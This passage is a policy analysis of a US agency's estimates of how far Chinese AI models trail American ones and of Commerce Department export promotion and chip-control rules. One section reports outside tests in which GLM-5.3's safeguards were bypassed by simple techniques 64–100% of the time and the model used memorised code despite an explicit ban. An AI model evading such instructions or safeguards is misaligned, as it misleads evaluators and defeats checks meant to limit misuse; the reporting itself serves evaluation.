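CAISI converts points into months by plotting the scores of leading models against their release dates and fitting one straight line for each country. A model counts as leading if it outscores every earlier model from the same country. The lag is the horizontal distance between the lines, or how long ago American models were at the level Chinese models have reached now. V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released roughly eight months earlier.

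Each of the two scores has a margin of error of 28 points. American models gained roughly 460 points in those eight months, or nearly 60 a month, so an error that size would shift the lag by only about two weeks. The choice of benchmarks matters far more. The formula sums up each model's ability in a single number, but V4 Pro was level with GPT-5.5 on one mathematics benchmark and solved only 32% of a set of hard hacking exercises, against 71% for GPT-5.5. The eight-month figure is an average over skills in which the real lag ranges from almost nothing to well over eight months.

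### Are the comparisons fair?

According to DeepSeek's own figures, V4 Pro was about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then only two months old. CAISI found a much longer lag, partly because it used benchmarks that DeepSeek had not reported, including two whose questions are not public. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public set of real programming problems, V4 Pro scored 74% and GPT-5.5 scored 81%. On PortBench, a private CAISI benchmark in which models rewrite programs in another language, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Z.ai placed the coding ability of its GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

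As with Scale's DualChem, keeping the questions private stops models from learning them in advance, but outsiders cannot check whether PortBench is a good test or happens to suit American models. In May CAISI said it would publish a detailed description. It also said it had committed to its whole set of benchmarks in advance and had not selected any for their results. A dated public list of the benchmarks would let others confirm this.

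CAISI also took steps that favoured the Chinese developers or at least protected them from its own mistakes. It used their recommended settings and reproduced some of their published scores to rule out errors in its set-up. It used a prompt supplied by Z.ai for GLM-5.2's mathematics tests, and the scores would have been 5–10% lower without it.

The benchmarks change from one report to the next. The V4 Pro evaluation included ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning on which V4 Pro scored 46% and GPT-5.5 scored 79%. The results for GLM-5.2 two months later do not include it. CAISI estimated the overall lag at eight months for V4 Pro and about six for GLM-5.2, but some of that improvement may come from leaving out a subject in which Chinese models were weak.

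CAISI compared V4 Pro's cost with that of only one American model, GPT-5.4 mini, because it excluded American models that performed significantly worse on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token (the small unit of text by which developers charge). This is reasonable for a buyer who wants the cheapest adequate model, but it doesn't measure V4 Pro's price advantage over the more expensive American models that many companies use. CAISI also counted only tasks that both models solved, which leaves out the money spent on failed attempts. V4 Pro was cheaper on five of the seven benchmarks, and its cost ranged from 53% lower to 41% higher than GPT-5.4 mini's. In 2025, by contrast, CAISI found that an American model cost 35% less on average than V3.1 for similar performance.

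Some of the lags that other testers have estimated are shorter than CAISI's, and some are longer. The research group Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had been four months behind closed ones on average since January 2026, on an index that combines many benchmarks. That is half of CAISI's figure for V4 Pro. For hacking, however, Epoch's estimate is longer than CAISI's. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind, while CAISI puts it about four months behind. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British institute AISI, puts GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro four to seven months behind. AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025. The figures do not measure quite the same thing, because Epoch and AISI compare open models with closed ones, while CAISI compares China with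 the United States. Still, CAISI's estimate for GLM-5.3 is the shortest of those published, which suggests that the agency was not trying to exaggerate China's weakness.

CAISI is open to suspicion of bias because its job includes promoting American AI. When the first report came out, Lutnick declared that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind" and called reliance on foreign AI dangerous. CAISI announced that DeepSeek lagged in performance, cost, security and adoption. The later reports are more restrained and include several findings in favor of Chinese models, such as V4 Pro's lower costs and GLM-5.2's resistance to hijacking. The measurements look more trustworthy than the publicity around the first report, but CAISI's choice of what to measure and publish is harder to judge.

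### What outside testers found in GLM-5.3

Tests by several other organisations broadly support CAISI's view of GLM-5.3's hacking ability. The security company Irregular gave the model 13 attack scenarios, each with several dependent stages. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported that it completed three at least once and refused none. This was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten scenarios in a separate Irregular test, though the scenarios were not identical. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

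Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, found an even smaller gap. In its tests, GLM-5.3 produced a working attack in 12% of attempts, against 14% for Anthropic's own Mythos, which the company has restricted because of its hacking ability, AsiaOne reported. Mythos appeared in April 2026, four months before GLM-5.3, a gap that fits CAISI's estimate fairly well. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got around GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time and never worked on the protected Claude models.

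Anthropic has a commercial interest in the comparison of safeguards, chose the techniques, and knows its own defences well. But Irregular found that GLM-5.3 refused none of its attack tasks, which suggests that the model's safeguards really are weak, at least for hacking. The capability result is less flattering to Anthropic, since it means that anyone can download a model close in capability to one of Anthropic's most restricted products.

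Irregular also found a problem that affects CAISI's benchmarks. In one set of tests, it planted flaws in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. Pogorelec reported that the model had used code it remembered from training in about 80% of the successful runs that researchers examined. Knowing the original program makes a planted change much easier to spot. In separate tests, Irregular explicitly banned the use of remembered code, but GLM-5.3 repeatedly used it anyway. Irregular had seen closed models rely on memory too, so the problem does not necessarily favour either country. But two of CAISI's main hacking benchmarks are public, and newer models are more likely to have seen their contents in training. Cutting off a model's internet access during the test does not stop it from using what it has already memorised.

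## How does Commerce promote AI exports while tightening controls on chips?

The Action Plan gave Commerce two export jobs that partly conflict. The White House wanted allies to adopt American AI so they would not depend on rivals, and it wanted to keep advanced computing power away from adversaries, above all China. The International Trade Administration promotes AI exports, while BIS decides which exports need a licence.

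### The American AI Exports Program

Executive Order 14320, which President Trump signed on the day the plan came out, gave Commerce 90 days to set up an export programme. Commerce launched the American AI Exports Program on 21 October 2025, the day of the deadline, according to Baker Botts' *U.S. Launches American AI Exports Program*. It is now called the American SI Exports Program. The programme promotes full-stack export packages, in which a group of companies offers a foreign buyer hardware, data services, models, security and applications together.

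Commerce first asked the public how the AI exports programme should work. It then invited American companies to form industry-led consortia and apply between 1 April and 30 June 2026, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce Begins Inaugural Call for Proposals* (2026). A team at the department checks that each proposal is complete and then reviews its substance. The commerce secretary evaluates the proposals in consultation with the secretaries of State, War and Energy and the director of the White House science office, according to Steptoe's *Department of Commerce Launches American AI Exports Program*.

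Consortia submitted 78 applications, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). On 16 November Commerce selected a first group of 33 consortia, including one led by the software company Salesforce. Salesforce's package is closer to business software than to a shipment of chips. It combines the company's cloud platform, its data-management business Informatica, and AI agents that run on Salesforce's own models or those of other companies, according to Stan's *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (2026).

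American diplomats will offer the packages to foreign governments and companies from what Commerce calls a "menu". Selected consortia get faster reviews of export licences, priority in government-to-government talks, and priority referrals for federal financing. A federal notice makes this help conditional, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Administration Plans to Name Nvidia* (2026), and a consortium can still be refused a licence or a loan.

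A second phase was due to open on 30 November for companies that already have a specific deal in view. Their "on-demand" consortia need to cover only the layers that the deal requires, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's website for the programme. Commerce is also setting up a National SI Center as the "primary national gateway" for AI exports, according to the International Trade Administration's *National SI Center* (2026). *National AI Center to Connect AI Firms With Federal Buyers* (Smith, 2026) reported that the centre, then called the National AI Center, also planned to work with the General Services Administration on evaluating AI for U.S. government use.

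The programme does not appear to have produced a sale yet. Commerce announced a chip deal with Qatar on 23 November, but its announcement, *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026), does not mention the programme. Commerce agreed to authorise up to 300,000 advanced chips through 2028, with up to 100,000 for Qatar's national AI company and up to 200,000 for data centres that American companies run in Qatar. The terms cover physical security, remote access and customer checks, and BIS is to monitor compliance.

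### Would companies make these sales anyway?

In June, Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) warned in *It’s Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* that the programme could simply approve deals that industry would pursue anyway. They wanted the administration to use it as a tool of economic statecraft. Salesforce's selection gives the objection some weight, because the company says its technology already supports government work in more than 30 countries. The objection applies even more to the on-demand phase, since applicants will already have a buyer identified.

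The government argues that American leadership depends on "our ability to export our AI to allies around the world", in the words of a Commerce under secretary quoted in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce Announces New American AI Exports Program Phase* (2026). Buyers have an alternative because Chinese open-weight models are free to download and only months behind. Federal credit could decide a sale to a government that cannot pay up front, and a small American supplier gains more from an embassy's introduction than Salesforce does. But Commerce would have to show that, without federal help, buyers would have chosen a Chinese supplier or bought nothing. The number of packages or the value of sales would not be enough to show this.

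### Location checks, chipmaking parts and allies

The White House asked Commerce to explore location verification, which uses features on a chip to check where it is. In one possible method, a server at a known site sends the chip a message and times the reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is no more than 1,500 kilometres away. A reply that fast to a server in Kuala Lumpur would show that the chip was not in Shenzhen, some 2,500 kilometres away.

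Some senators want to go further and have Commerce track AI chips, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). BIS's latest chip rule relies mainly on sellers and data centres to investigate their customers. Location checks would not replace those investigations, because a developer in Shenzhen can use a chip in Malaysia over the internet.

The plan also called for controls on sub-systems, the components of chipmaking machines. The United States and its allies restrict many complete machines but leave a number of their parts uncontrolled, so a Chinese toolmaker can buy the parts and build the machine itself. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had last made major changes to its chipmaking controls in December 2024, in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). As of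 late August 2026, the Wilson Center had found no major revision, and BIS's summary of its November rule does not mention sub-systems.

American controls work poorly if a Dutch or Japanese company can sell what an American one cannot, so the White House wanted allies to adopt matching restrictions. That work is evidently unfinished, since senators are still proposing to force the Netherlands and Japan to match American limits on sales to Chinese chipmakers. The administration has also offered incentives. In August the State Department launched a programme to speed up trade in AI-related goods with allies, according to PYMNTS's *US Aims to Boost Trade of AI-Related Goods With Allies* (2026).

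### Diversion and the Megaspeed case

The fourth request was for Commerce to work with the intelligence agencies to counter diversion, the movement of controlled chips to a forbidden user or country after a lawful sale. This cooperation became strained over Megaspeed International, a Singapore-based company that sells computing power to Chinese firms from data centres in South-East Asia. American authorities suspect Megaspeed of diverting advanced Nvidia chips to China.

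In a joint statement on 16 November, the Commerce and Justice departments defended their handling of the case. Commerce opened an investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. The next month Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, and Commerce agents inspected the company's sites with Singaporean law enforcement. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation. The departments promised to pursue "any criminal conduct that may have occurred", which leaves open whether anyone will face charges.

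Other officials say Commerce resisted acting against Megaspeed. *Inside Bessent's Situation Room confrontation with Lutnick over China chip security* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) reports that White House and intelligence officials had pressed Lutnick about the company since autumn 2025. They wanted it added to the Entity List, BIS's list of foreign organisations that face special licence requirements. The article's unnamed sources said Lutnick feared escalating the trade war with China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent reportedly challenged Lutnick over the matter in the White House Situation Room on 5 November. Commerce denies that the conversation took place.

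Bessent repeated his complaint in public, saying that the Treasury, Defense and State departments all favoured restrictions but that only Commerce could impose them (Rogelberg, 2026, *Scott Bessent says Treasury wanted to blacklist Megaspeed 'for months'*). President Trump acknowledged the tension and suggested that Lutnick may have delayed to avoid a "blow up" with China.

Curi and Caputo found from the government's official register that Commerce had not added any company to the Entity List for more than a year. This seems at odds with *Mind the Gap* (Powers, 2026), a Center for Strategic and International Studies analysis that describes Commerce as emphasising enforcement. Both can be true, because pursuing an exporter for a past violation causes little diplomatic trouble, whereas adding a Chinese company to the list can upset a trade truce.

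### What China can buy

The United States bans sales of its most advanced AI chips to China but allows some sales of older ones. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security stopped presuming that it would deny export licenses for certain chips, including Nvidia's H200 and AMD's comparable MI325X, and began reviewing applications case by case (*Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, 2026). An independent laboratory in the United States must confirm the chips' capabilities, and exporters must list intended remote users with ties to China or any of several other countries, according to PolicyRisk's *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached*.

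By 11 May 2026, BIS had approved 879,868 such chips for companies with Chinese ties, about a quarter of the 3.4 million that Nvidia and AMD had requested. The House Foreign Affairs Committee released the figures in November, according to ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026). The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba and 43,000 for Baidu. The Defense Department has identified all three companies as having ties to the Chinese military.

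Actual sales may be much lower. Nvidia described its H200 shipments as limited and said in November that they had stopped despite the approvals. The current policy still allows sales under certain conditions.

### The rule of November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) is the most substantial new control since the plan. It is an interim final rule, which binds people at once, with the agency considering comments afterwards. It took effect on 19 November and remains open for comment until 19 January 2027.

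In an unusual disclaimer of authorship, BIS's press release describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council (Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026)). BIS gave no reason for the wording, but it followed a week in which Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned after scrutiny of his ties to a former Megaspeed executive, and Bessent publicly blamed Commerce for inaction. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) called the rule the first policy response to the scandal. The Treasury and the council had apparently taken over a job that they thought Commerce was neglecting. Commerce may also have wanted to leave responsibility for the rule with them, as the president departed that day for a trip on which he expected to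 meet Xi Jinping.

Companies already needed a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world to a business with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or Country Group D:5, the US list of arms-embargoed countries, which includes China. The new rule extends the requirement to chips for any data centre that will give such a business remote access to a significant amount of computing power. BIS will decide applications case by case. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that pick products for an online shop.

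"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in the numbers it handles. An H200 performs about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so it scores roughly 15,800, and the threshold equals about 760 H200s. BIS counts data centres together if they are networked to work as one, so an operator cannot avoid the threshold by spreading a customer's computing across linked sites.

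The owner or operator of a data centre must also get a licence if the centre buys chips for local customers and later starts renting a significant amount of computing to a Chinese company. Data centres that already had such Chinese customers when BIS published the rule have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".

Sellers now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher than normal risk of diversion. Sales to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the seller meets reporting requirements. The commerce secretary can add countries after consulting the secretary of state or the national security adviser. BIS also threatens import restrictions and other measures against countries that tolerate evasion.

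**Chip manufacturers.** The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) presumes that an advanced logic chip is a controlled data-centre chip unless the factory that makes or packages it can show otherwise. *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (BIS, January 2025) set out ways to do so. The new rule removes some of them when the chip's designer comes from a place to which AI chips can't be exported without a licence. This makes it harder for a Chinese designer to have a powerful AI chip made in a third country by passing it off as something less sensitive.

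**The AI Diffusion Rule.** The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued this rule, the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), in the last days of the Biden administration. It would have set up tiered licensing for chips worldwide and controlled the trained parameters of some closed models. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, but left it in place for another 18 months, and companies were unsure which parts still applied. In May 2026 BIS had to remind exporters that the older licence requirement for Chinese-owned companies abroad remained in force, as Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* explains. The November rule rescinds most of the framework.

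### One data centre, three kinds of customer

Suppose a company wants to ship 2,000 H200s to a new data centre in Malaysia. If an American company runs the centre for Malaysian clients, the seller needs no licence but must report the transaction. If a Singaporean company runs it for the same clients, the seller needs a licence, because Malaysia is one of the five countries and the exemption covers only American-owned companies.

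If a Chinese AI developer rents all 2,000 chips, well over the threshold of about 760, both operators' suppliers need a licence. American ownership does not remove this requirement, because the exemption applies only to the five-country requirement. If the developer rents just 500 chips and the rest serve Malaysian clients, the American operator is back below the threshold.

| Customer of the Malaysian data centre | American operator | Singaporean operator |
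|---|---|---|
| Malaysian companies | No licence, but the seller must report | Licence, because of the country |
| Chinese AI developer, 500 chips | No licence, but the seller must report | Licence, because of the country |
| Chinese AI developer, 2,000 chips | Licence, because of the customer | Licence, because of both country and customer |

The results depend on what the seller knows or should find out. A Chinese developer could rent through a subsidiary or a local reseller, so BIS requires data centres and sellers to look into who directly or indirectly owns and controls their customers.

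### Where the two jobs collide

Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil are natural customers for American AI, but BIS has just made it harder to sell chips to companies based there. The change affects American cloud companies less, because they can build in all five countries without a licence as long as they stay below the threshold for Chinese customers. A government that wants its own company to own the hardware has to wait for BIS to approve a licence. The controls therefore also promote exports in which Americans keep operating the hardware. The Qatar deal similarly sets aside two-thirds of the chips for American operators.

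The rule also makes the export programme more valuable to its members. Before November, BIS was not enforcing a general licence requirement for Malaysia, so a faster licence review meant little to a company selling there. A faster review could now determine which supplier delivers first. BIS will be under pressure to hurry applications that another part of Commerce is promoting, for exports to countries that BIS itself has singled out as diversion risks.

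The policy on China is harder to defend as consistent. A Chinese company that rents the equivalent of 800 H200s in Malaysia triggers a licence requirement meant to stop it training advanced models, yet BIS has approved 150,000 chips of that class for Tencent. In partial defence of the policy, direct sales also require licences and come with conditions, and a foreign data centre could rent out newer chips that China cannot buy at all. Bessent, whose department helped write the rule, sees no need to go further, saying on 20 November that "the proper chip restrictions are in place."

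Industry's early objections concern the rule's reach. Morrison Foerster, a law firm that advises technology companies, identified the threshold and the counting of linked data centres as points to contest in comments. It also called BIS's assertions about the legality of earlier remote-access arrangements "significant but contestable", which could matter a great deal to companies that rented computing to Chinese customers believing it was lawful. Powers adds that BIS is engaging less with industry, which makes complicated rules harder to follow. Nvidia has been conciliatory. On 30 November it announced expanded export-control and national security programmes, just before Huang, by then reinstated as chief executive, was due to testify to Congress (Dille, 2026, *Nvidia announces expanded export control and national security programs*).

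Advocates of stricter controls have won much of what they wanted on remote access. The House passed a bill by Representative Michael Lawler, a New York Republican, to bring remote access under export controls. Lawler had argued that existing law let China reach American technology "through the cloud". Supporters still have reason to want the bill, since BIS can suspend a rule without a vote in Congress. On 10 November 2025, BIS suspended its new controls on the affiliates of blacklisted companies for a year, six weeks after issuing them (Federal Register, 2025).
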